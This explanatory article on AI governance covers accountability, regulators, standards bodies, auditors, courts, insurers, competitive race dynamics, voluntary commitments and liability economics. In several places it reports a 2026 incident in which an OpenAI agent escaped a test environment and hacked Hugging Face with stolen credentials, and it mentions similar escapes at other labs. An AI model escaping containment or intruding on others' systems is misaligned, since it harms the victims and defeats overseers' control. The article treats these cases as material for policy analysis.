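# Institutions for AI Safety: Regulators, Technical Standards, Liability and International Cooperation

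## Which institutions hold AI developers to account?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are the companies that build and train AI systems. A small group of them, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Legislatures, regulators, standards bodies, auditors, government testing institutes, courts, insurers and international organisations each oversee some part of what AI developers do. Much of this oversight is new. The first government institutes for testing advanced AI date from 2023, and the European Union's regulator gained the power to fine model developers only in August 2026.

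Several of these institutions responded to an incident in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that one of its AI agents (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Within four months, the European Union had opened an investigation, a United Nations panel had published a brief on the incident, and California's attorney general had sued OpenAI.

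### What accountability means

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, here an AI developer, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, an agency or a parliament, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The word is often used more loosely to mean little more than good behaviour, and Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Much of the research on AI has since adopted his narrower meaning.

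A developer that publishes a long safety report has been transparent, but no particular body has to read the report, question it or respond to it. Bovens therefore treats openness as a precondition of accountability rather than a form of it. Accountability also requires that the actor could face consequences, even if none follow; otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. These consequences need not be legal penalties, and can include a veto, a forced resignation or damaging publicity.

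California's dealings with OpenAI follow this pattern closely. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August 2026 and then served a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November Bonta sued, asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from practices the suit calls risky. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The court will now decide the case and any consequences.

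In this case one body asks the questions and another decides, a division that Bovens allows for. Many public audit offices can expose waste but cannot order anyone to stop it, so they depend on a parliament to put pressure on the minister responsible. By the same reasoning, AI auditors and testing institutes that have no power to punish still have a place in the system, provided that another body acts on their findings.

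*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 peer-reviewed studies that bear on accountability for applications of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It sorted the subject into five dimensions: disclosure and justification, human oversight, organisational governance, the moral and professional duties of individuals, and enforcement and redress. Disclosure and oversight received the most attention. Enforcement and redress, meaning whether anyone investigates failures, penalises them and puts them right, received the least. This lack of research leaves policymakers with little evidence on which consequences change a company's behaviour, though it does not prove that enforcement itself is lacking. The studies also mostly concern the use of AI in settings such as hospitals and banks, not the training of frontier models.

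### What each institution can and cannot do

Legislatures can create new duties and give an agency the money and powers to enforce them. But they are poorly placed to examine a model themselves, and statutes take a long time to write and amend, so legislators tend to state duties in general terms and leave the detail to others.

Regulators apply the law from day to day. In the European Union, the AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the Office, has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests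 for information* (Mätzler). The law limits what a regulator can do, and staffing often limits it further. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), bring experts together to agree on technical standards, which set out requirements or methods precisely enough for someone to check compliance. These bodies cannot make anyone follow their standards, and they work slowly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, notes that traditional standards change over years while AI capabilities change within months.

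An external auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. Auditors depend on the developer for access and often for payment, and they cannot order changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that another institution oversee auditors by accrediting them, inspecting their work and fining those who seriously breach auditing standards.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. They can run tests that involve national security, for which private auditors may lack clearance. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes their main weaknesses: many rely on companies to grant access voluntarily, and all compete with far richer employers for engineers.

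Courts can compel a company to produce evidence, order it to change its conduct and make it compensate the people it has harmed. However, a court can act only when someone brings a case, usually after the damage has occurred. The claimant must then prove what went wrong inside a system that the defendant understands far better.

An insurer takes on the cost of possible harm in return for a premium. It can charge careless developers more, refuse to cover them, or require certain tests as a condition of the policy. Insurers can influence only companies that want or need insurance, and they normally set prices from records of past losses, which are short for advanced AI.

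International bodies can pool evidence and help governments agree on common rules, but they can generally bind only the states that consent. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created, published its brief on the OpenAI incident. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports the brief's main warning that people may not be able to keep control of more capable systems just because they stopped this incident. The panel cannot make a company or a government act on that warning.

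| Institution | Main power | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Creates duties and enforcement powers | Slow; limited technical knowledge | California's frontier AI law, SB 53 |
| Regulator | Demands information, investigates, fines | Limited mandate and staff | The EU AI Office's information requests of August 2026 |
| Standards body | Defines requirements that others can check | Cannot compel anyone | ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation |
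| External auditor | Checks a developer's claims | Depends on the developer for access | The independent reports that OpenAI cites in its defence |
| AI safety institute | Tests models for government | Access often voluntary | The network that ten countries and the EU announced in May 2024 |
| Court | Orders compensation or changes in conduct | Waits for a case, usually after harm | California's suit against OpenAI |
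| Insurer | Prices risk and sets conditions for cover | Short record of losses | A proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* that insurers help fund public assessments of auditors |
| International body | Pools evidence, coordinates governments | Cannot bind unwilling states | The UN panel's brief of September 2026 |

### From a duty to a consequence

Each institution holds only some of these powers, so the order in which they pass work to one another matters. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) point out in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that people tend to equate regulation with rules, although writing them is a small part of it. The full process starts with identifying a problem and designing a response, then continues through supervision, enforcement and revision.

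Suppose a law required only that developers test whether a model can help with cyberattacks before releasing it. A standards body would then have to define what counts as help and how hard developers must try to elicit it. Its standard might require testers to have the model attack 50 practice systems, ten times each, with common hacking tools and with the model's safety filters switched off. It might also set the number of successful break-ins above which the developer must add safeguards and test again.

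The developer then runs the test, and an auditor or a safety institute repeats part of it on the same version of the model. Their results go to the regulator. If the model has crossed the threshold and the developer plans to release it unchanged, the regulator can block the release or impose a fine, and the developer can challenge that decision in court. Suppose the model passes, but criminals later use it for a kind of attack that none of the 50 practice systems covered. A report of the attack should reach the standards body, which adds the missing case. If the duty was too narrow, the report should perhaps reach the legislature too.

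Taking away any one of these steps weakens the rest, and events in 2026 supply real parallels for several of the gaps.

Without the law, nobody has to run the test. California's governor vetoed a broader AI safety bill before signing SB 53, and the narrower law did not cover the OpenAI hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The attorney general has sued OpenAI, accusing it of being a "public nuisance", a legal category far older than AI.

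If a law requires testing but no standard specifies how to do it, a developer could put twenty textbook questions to its model, record that it refused them all and truthfully report that it had done a test. A regulator would struggle to prove a breach, and nobody could compare one developer's results with another's.

When no outsider gathers evidence, a regulator knows only what the company chooses to tell it. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese financial outlet Yicai).

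An auditor may publish a dangerous result and the developer may still release the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider this close to the current situation at most frontier laboratories, where outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They call a company answerable if there is a record of who made which decisions, and accountable only if its explanation of those decisions can lead to a correction, a remedy or a penalty.

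The loss of the final step, reporting, is easier to overlook, because the other institutions can keep working as designed while the rule becomes outdated. The invented duty has this kind of flaw. It applies "before release", which assumes that the danger begins when the public gets the model. Yet OpenAI's agents broke out during internal training and cybersecurity evaluations, so a developer could cause harm while running the test that the law requires. Google and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes, according to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Reports of such cases give lawmakers a reason to extend the duty to how securely developers run their tests. An existing law may have the same problem, since Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing.

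In practice, institutions seldom develop in this order. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, and some standards for managing AI were published before any law referred to them.

### Binding law, standards and voluntary commitments

A rule's force depends only partly on whether a parliament passed it. Erdélyi and Goldsmith borrow a test from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who classify rules by whether they create a legal obligation, how precise they are, and whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply them. "Hard" law has all three qualities, although a court or regulator may supply the precision later. "Soft" law falls short on at least one.

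Even a precise technical standard may not bind anyone. Organisations can choose whether to follow ISO/IEC 42001, and those that do can pay an accredited body to certify that they comply. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards agency, is also voluntary. Such documents gain force when other rules or decisions refer to them. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that the NIST framework came to matter in practice through government purchasing guidance, sectoral regulators' decisions and references in state laws.

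A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces directly. In September 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Such a promise can take effect within weeks and go further than any legislature has gone. But the company can withdraw it, reinterpret it or quietly let it lapse. In Bovens's terms, the promise has no forum unless someone outside the company gains the standing to judge whether the company kept it.

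The categories partly overlap. For example, signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is optional, but as Mätzler explains, a provider that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the underlying duties.

A developer's public promises may also carry legal weight it never intended. Alongside the nuisance claim, California alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about safety and security were deceptive. If the court agrees, judges could hold a company to its own statements even where no AI law sets a standard. That would give developers a strong reason to keep their promises, but it might also lead them to promise less.

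## Why can no single company or agency keep AI safe alone?

AI developers already have reasons to be careful. An unsafe product can lose customers, attract lawsuits and invite stricter rules, and many of the people who build AI care about its effects on others. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI, argued that these incentives appear weaker in AI than in other industries. The paper supplies much of the reasoning behind shared oversight, which rests on five arguments. They concern who bears the harm, how competition affects a careful company, who holds the information, how one harm can involve many companies, and how far any agency's authority reaches.

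### Harm to outsiders

Customers can stop buying a product that injures them, but people who never bought it have no such power over the seller. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' occupants. Economists call such costs to outsiders negative externalities, and a company that does not pay for them has too little reason to prevent them.

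Suppose a company could spend $10 million on extra testing to prevent harm worth $50 million on average. If customers and courts would make the company bear only $5 million of that harm, skipping the tests would leave it $5 million better off and society as a whole $40 million worse off.

How much this matters depends on how much of the harm the company itself bears. The Hugging Face hack struck an outsider, but it also hurt OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and California later sued. These consequences came only after the damage, though they may make OpenAI and its rivals more careful next time. Other harms may never affect the company responsible. Nobody can trace a general loss of trust in online information to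 one developer, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns.

### Competition between developers

Competition may also lead a company to cut safety work it would rather keep. If one developer spends less on testing to move faster, its rivals fall behind unless they do the same. They can all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems.

Askell and colleagues model this as a game between two companies. Each either "cooperates", by keeping its safety work at an acceptable level, or "defects", by letting it fall below that level. They use letters for the payoffs. The numbers here are invented, and a higher number is better for the company that gets it.

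| | B stays careful | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A cuts safety** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B stays careful, A gets 6 by staying careful too and 8 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 1 by staying careful and 3 by cutting. Cutting is worth two more to A either way, and B faces the same choice. So both cut and get 3 each, although each would have got 6 if both had stayed careful.

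Trust does not solve this problem in its simplest form. Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will stay careful. A does better by staying careful only if

6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*).

The left side is 1 + 5*p* and the right side is 3 + 5*p*, so no value of *p* satisfies the condition. Even if A is certain that B will comply, A gains by taking advantage of B.

Trust starts to matter when each company expects the other to respond in kind, which is more plausible if they deal with each other repeatedly and can check each other's behavior. Suppose A believes there is a 90% chance that B will stay careful if A does, but only a 10% chance if A cuts back on safety. Staying careful is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5 to A, while cutting back is worth 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5.

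Changing the payoffs can also help. If customers leave a company that is visibly less safe than its rival, the payoff for being the only one to cut safety might fall from 8 to 5. A would then stay careful if it thought B was more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A regulator can make trust unnecessary. If every company that cuts safety expects to lose 3 in fines, cutting yields 5 against a careful rival and 0 against a careless one, while staying careful still yields 6 and 1.

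Such a fine has to be likely as well as large. A penalty of 10 with a 30% chance of detection produces the expected loss of 3. If the chance drops to 15%, the expected loss falls to 1.5, and both companies go back to cutting.

Askell and colleagues assume in their model that being first is worth a good deal, but they acknowledge that this may be wrong, since later entrants can copy the leader's research. They also point out that real companies choose among many levels of safety, sometimes neglect it unintentionally, and cannot always tell whether a rival has broken an agreement. Drug companies also hurry to market, but without a similar collapse in safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and market pressure, which have made unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them.

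People inside the AI industry report this kind of pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories are well placed to notice this pressure, but the statement does not measure how much the pressure has reduced safety work.

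### What outsiders cannot see

Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model any better than airline passengers can judge the software that flies the plane. Regulators can judge it somewhat better, but without good information they may set rules that are too strict or too lax. The invented fine also depends on good information, because it stops both companies from cutting safety only if the regulator can detect enough of the violations.

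The developer's advantage has limits. Neural networks, the technology behind these models, are hard to interpret, and Askell and colleagues warn that a company may be overconfident about its own system. An outsider may therefore notice a danger that the company has missed or would prefer to hide.

Better access can narrow the gap, and Anthropic has promised it to outside evaluators for that purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, set out a plan for evaluators to examine training processes as well as finished models, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November and that a White House accord had encouraged similar steps across the industry.

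### Harms with several contributors

Sometimes no single company could prevent the harm even if it wanted to. A fraudster might write messages with one company's model, imitate a relative's voice with another's, run the operation on a third company's servers and collect the money through a bank. Each of the four sees only a fragment, which may look innocent. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that no actor can contain system-wide dangers such as cyber risks and waves of disinformation alone. Organisations that plan separately may also duplicate some work, leave other work undone and adopt incompatible emergency procedures.

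A company can sometimes prevent an attack alone. If only its model can carry out the crucial step, the company can block that step. But this position may not last long. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Once a rival's model can carry out the same step, the first company's safeguard protects people only if the rival has one too.

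### The reach of any one agency

Unlike a company, a government agency can impose the same duty on all the developers it oversees, which is what the race requires. But Mengesha observes that the relevant actors include AI laboratories, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure, regulators and civil society, and that nobody has authority over them all. AI companies can also move abroad fairly easily, so strict national rules might drive development elsewhere.

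A country with a large market has some power over foreign companies that want to sell there. The EU, for example, can restrict access to models. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition between countries can raise regulatory standards as well as lower them. But control over market access gives a regulator much less power over a model that a foreign developer uses only internally or sells only in other countries.

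How much this matters depends partly on how long safety work will take. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small would require slowing AI development for many years. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so he concludes that international coordination is probably necessary. He reads Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as more hopeful about what the United States could achieve alone. A central world authority could solve this problem only if the rival states agreed to create it.

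### Safety as control at several levels

If several institutions must share the work, they also need to pass information to one another. Jens Rasmussen and Nancy Leveson, who studied industrial accidents, explained why.

*Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a hierarchy of control that runs from the legislature through regulators, company leaders and managers to the staff who operate a dangerous process. Laws, rules and plans pass down the hierarchy, and reports of what is happening pass up. People at every level are also under pressure to save money and effort. They make small changes that seem sensible to them, but nobody sees all the changes together, so the system can drift towards the limit of safe operation. An operator's slip may then set off an accident that many earlier decisions had made possible.

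Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed this into a broader theory in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which treats safety as a problem of control. Each level sets limits for the one below and needs feedback to know whether they are being met. A thermostat with a faulty thermometer switches the heating on and off at the wrong times. Similarly, a regulator with an outdated picture of a factory may carefully enforce rules that no longer suit it.

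One of Leveson's cases is Walkerton, a Canadian town where contaminated drinking water killed seven people in 2000. The province had left water testing to private laboratories without requiring them to report bad results to the authorities. The laboratory told the local water utility about the contamination, but the utility's manager assured health officials, who would have acted on the result, that the water was fine. Residents got their warning days late.

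For AI, the hierarchy might run from a parliament to a regulator, a developer's board, its research managers, its engineers and the model. The complaint that the EU learned of the Hugging Face hack from a blog post is about poor feedback from the lower levels to the upper ones. Evaluators inside the company could also pass on such news, if they can report it to someone outside.

The theory is more useful for organising an investigation than for predicting an accident. With hindsight, an investigator can nearly always find some feedback that failed, but it is harder to say beforehand which link most needs strengthening. Factory engineers usually understand the process they run, whereas AI developers often cannot explain why a model behaved as it did, so even prompt and honest reports may give regulators an incomplete picture.

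### How companies have kept their promises

Voluntary commitments can show how much companies do when no law compels them. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to accept eight commitments on model safety, model security and public trust. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had paid outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

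| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies scored 53% on average. The six highest scorers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Results varied even more between commitments. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images. Many got full marks for marking because they made no products that generate audio or images, and the eight that did averaged 84%.

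The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The average is given as 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section, and the individual scores fit the lower figure.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, since most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cut-off. A company with a high score might have acted the same way without the commitments. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were often vague and included no way to monitor them.

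Leading developers went further in a second set of promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable and to publish a framework for staying below them. If they could not reduce a model's risk enough, they would not develop or deploy it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had failed to publish a framework.

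In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that did exist against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers accept that comparing a new industry with much older ones naturally produces low marks. The vagueness they criticize is harder to excuse, because the wording often makes it impossible to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

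Later reviews were not much more encouraging. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published grades that seven experts had given nine companies. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that Anthropic led in five of the six areas. But the industry as a whole was failing to address threats to humanity's survival, according to Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes an outside review which found that leading companies had quietly retreated from some safety protocols. Competition may be one reason. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous level of capability without them.

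### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down before its competitors did, which the simplest version of the race model would not predict. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, its CEO, wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the decision and that Amodei was willing to extend the delay.

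The company had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so it had new shareholders to answer to. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that included alignment. These burdens make the decision stronger evidence of good intentions than another published principle would be.

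Its effect on the wider race was probably small. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continued while the training run was delayed. The group expected a larger effect from another Anthropic measure, a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. If Anthropic kept to this as AI research became increasingly automated, the group projected that AI would become able to fully automate that research a median of about two weeks later than it otherwise would.

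Anthropic wanted the delay mainly for security work, a benefit these estimates do not measure. Six weeks of that work could prevent the theft of Anthropic's model even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost on schedule, but it would not protect competitors' models. After earlier slowdowns in the industry, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that pacing had to be predictable and verifiable across all the leading companies. Anthropic similarly said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that a pause would hold only if the other leading laboratories joined and could credibly show that they had slowed down.

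### The case for self-governance

Supporters of self-governance can use some of these arguments too. If developers know the most about their models, they could say, then developers are also best placed to design the safeguards. Developers can also act quickly. For example, Anthropic had outside evaluators at work within three months of promising them access.

Reputation could then spread good practice, in what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top." When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes.

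This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the head of the company that benefits most if people believe it. It also depends on what outsiders can see. A job candidate can learn that a company has published a safety framework, but will struggle to find out how well it guards its model weights, which is where the White House signatories scored worst.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence its rivals, but that doing so encourages them to build more powerful systems faster. If even the best company's practices are inadequate, persuading other companies to copy them will not be enough. Amodei accepts that leading the field is in tension with not speeding it up. Rather than leaving safety to companies, his November essay calls for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous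 models.

Self-regulation has also worked better in other industries when backed by a public authority. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear companies inspect one another's plants, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Researchers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One likely reason is its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can monitor the scheme and impose penalties.

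## Which risks call for rules in advance, and which for lawsuits afterwards?

Governments have two main ways to make companies take more care than they would on their own. A regulator can demand precautions in advance, such as testing a model before release. Or courts can make a company compensate the people it harms, which gives it a reason to prevent the harm. Most such claims fall under tort law, which covers harm that people and companies cause one another. Its usual standard is negligence, which requires the victim to show that the defendant took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant has to pay however careful it was.

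In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) proposed choosing between rules in advance and lawsuits afterwards based on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether whoever causes the harm could pay for it, whether the victims would sue, and what each method costs to run.

His earlier working paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives some examples. Someone cutting down a tree in the garden can judge better than an official whether it will hit the neighbour's garage. Lawsuits work well here because the damage is modest, the neighbour knows whom to blame, and nobody has to pay for inspectors. A collapsing dam, however, may do more damage than its owner could pay for. Victims of pollution that causes cancer may never sue, because the disease may appear long afterwards and have several possible causes.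 Safety rules are more useful in such cases, particularly if government specialists understand the danger at least as well as the company does. But inspectors have to check safe sites as well as dangerous ones, whereas lawsuits cost money only after an accident.

### How the two tools compare in numbers

In a second 1984 paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell turned the first three tests into mathematics. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society bears the cost of both care and accidents, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

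*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

A firm that worries only about lawsuits does a different sum. It cannot pay out more than its assets, *y*, so the most it can lose is the smaller of *h* and *y*, written min(*h*, *y*). Its victims may also fail to sue or to win. If they succeed with probability *q*, the firm minimises

*x* + *q* *p*(*x*) min(*h*, *y*).

The firm takes the level of care that would be right if an accident did only *q* × min(*h*, *y*) of harm. Unless victims always win and the firm can always pay, this figure is too low, so the firm takes too little care.

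Suppose a developer's model could cause $20 billion of harm. With no special care, the chance of this is 2%. Moderate care costs $50 million and lowers the chance to 1%, while high care costs $150 million and lowers it to 0.2%. Each figure in the table is the cost of care plus the expected cost of the harm, in millions of dollars. The cheapest option in each column is in bold.

| Level of care | Cost to society | Cost to a firm with $2 billion in assets | Cost to a firm that can pay but loses in court half the time | Cost to society as estimated by a regulator who thinks the harm is $6 billion |
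|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | **40** | 200 | 120 |
| Moderate | 250 | 70 | **150** | **110** |
| High | **190** | 154 | 170 | 162 |

High care is best for society because it has the lowest total cost, $190 million, made up of $150 million of precautions and $40 million of expected harm. But a firm with $2 billion can lose at most a tenth of the harm it might cause. High care would cost it $154 million in precautions and expected damages, and no care would cost it only $40 million, so it takes no care. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay for the harm, which leaves it too little reason to prevent it. Even a large company can be judgment-proof if the possible harm is large enough.

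The firm in the next column could pay the full $20 billion but expects to lose in court only half the time, perhaps because victims struggle to trace the harm to its model, so it takes only moderate care. Courts could in theory correct this by awarding double damages when victims win, but the firm would then need $40 billion to pay them.

The regulator can order any level of care, regardless of the firm's assets or whether anyone sues. But it underestimates the harm, so it too settles on moderate care. In Shavell's own version, the regulator knows the average risk but cannot tell firms apart, so it sets one standard for all. That standard is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous.

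### Using both

A rule requiring moderate care would raise the $2 billion firm from no care to that level, cutting the expected cost to society from $400 million to $250 million. The cost would not fall to $190 million, because the rule requires too little and the firm has no reason to do more. The rule would change nothing for the firm that loses half its cases, since lawsuits have already brought it to moderate care.

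Combining rules with lawsuits helps most when firms differ. Suppose one firm has $2 billion, too little to pay in full for the harm it might cause, while another can pay in full and expects to lose nine cases in ten. With lawsuits alone, the poorer firm takes no care and the richer one takes high care, at a total cost to society of $590 million. With the rule alone, both take moderate care and the total is $500 million. With both, the rule brings the poorer firm up to moderate care, lawsuits keep the richer one at high care, and the total falls to $440 million, compared with an ideal of $380 million.

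Shavell concluded that it is usually best to use both rules and lawsuits, and that regulators can then set a lower minimum than they would without lawsuits. In his example, each firm could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without lawsuits, the best rule requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms have $80,000 each and victims sue 90% of the time, the best minimum drops to $70, because most firms will spend more than that anyway. If firms have $60,000 each and victims sue 50% of the time, the threat of a suit is too weak to make any firm spend more than the rule requires, and the best minimum returns to $86.12. For the worst AI risks, companies could not pay for the harm and victims might never reach court, so a regulator should not weaken its demands in the hope that lawsuits will make up the difference.

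Economists had generally treated rules and lawsuits as substitutes. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argued that they can also be complements, because negligence law works badly when firms are unsure what a court will accept as reasonable care. A firm that knows the standard has a strong reason to meet it, since it will then owe nothing, but firms often have to guess. Suppose a firm able to pay damages in full thinks there is a 60% chance that a court would accept moderate care. Moderate care then costs it $50 million plus 40% of the $200 million in expected harm, or $130 million. High care costs $150 million, so the firm chooses moderate care.

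A safety rule can prevent that gamble by setting a minimum. Kolstad and colleagues agree with Shavell that this minimum should be lower than if the regulator were acting alone. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, completed the argument by adding a mild assumption. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* makes a related case for combining rules and lawsuits when an accident kills or badly injures people, because damages cannot fully compensate the victims. Rules and lawsuits are therefore partly substitutes, because stronger lawsuits allow a looser rule, but using both often works better than using either alone.

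### Three kinds of AI harm

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that two medicines are safe to take together, and the patient ends up in hospital. A large developer could pay for this injury, but a small company that built a health app on the developer's model might not be able to. Even if the patient kept the conversation, they would still have to prove that the advice caused the injury. Nobody could check every possible answer in advance, so lawsuits can handle many such cases, with rules for dangers that experts already understand, such as well-known drug interactions. Lawsuits would do less about advice that leaves thousands of people slightly worse off, since few of them would notice and fewer would sue.

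An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers is a harder case. The argument for lawsuits is that the developer knows far more than a regulator about how it trains and contains its agents, and could probably pay for the damage from most single intrusions. But the victim may never find out who broke in. OpenAI announced its agent's part in the Hugging Face hack, but a company that kept quiet might never be sued. Rules requiring developers to record what their agents do and report any escape would make lawsuits more likely to succeed. They would also cost little to run, because few companies train frontier models.

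The case for rules in advance is strongest for a mass-casualty event, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design. No developer could compensate the victims. The victims might also struggle to prove that the attack would have failed without the model, especially if the attackers used several tools, and in the worst case no courts would survive to hear their claims. Checking a handful of developers in advance would cost little compared with such a loss.

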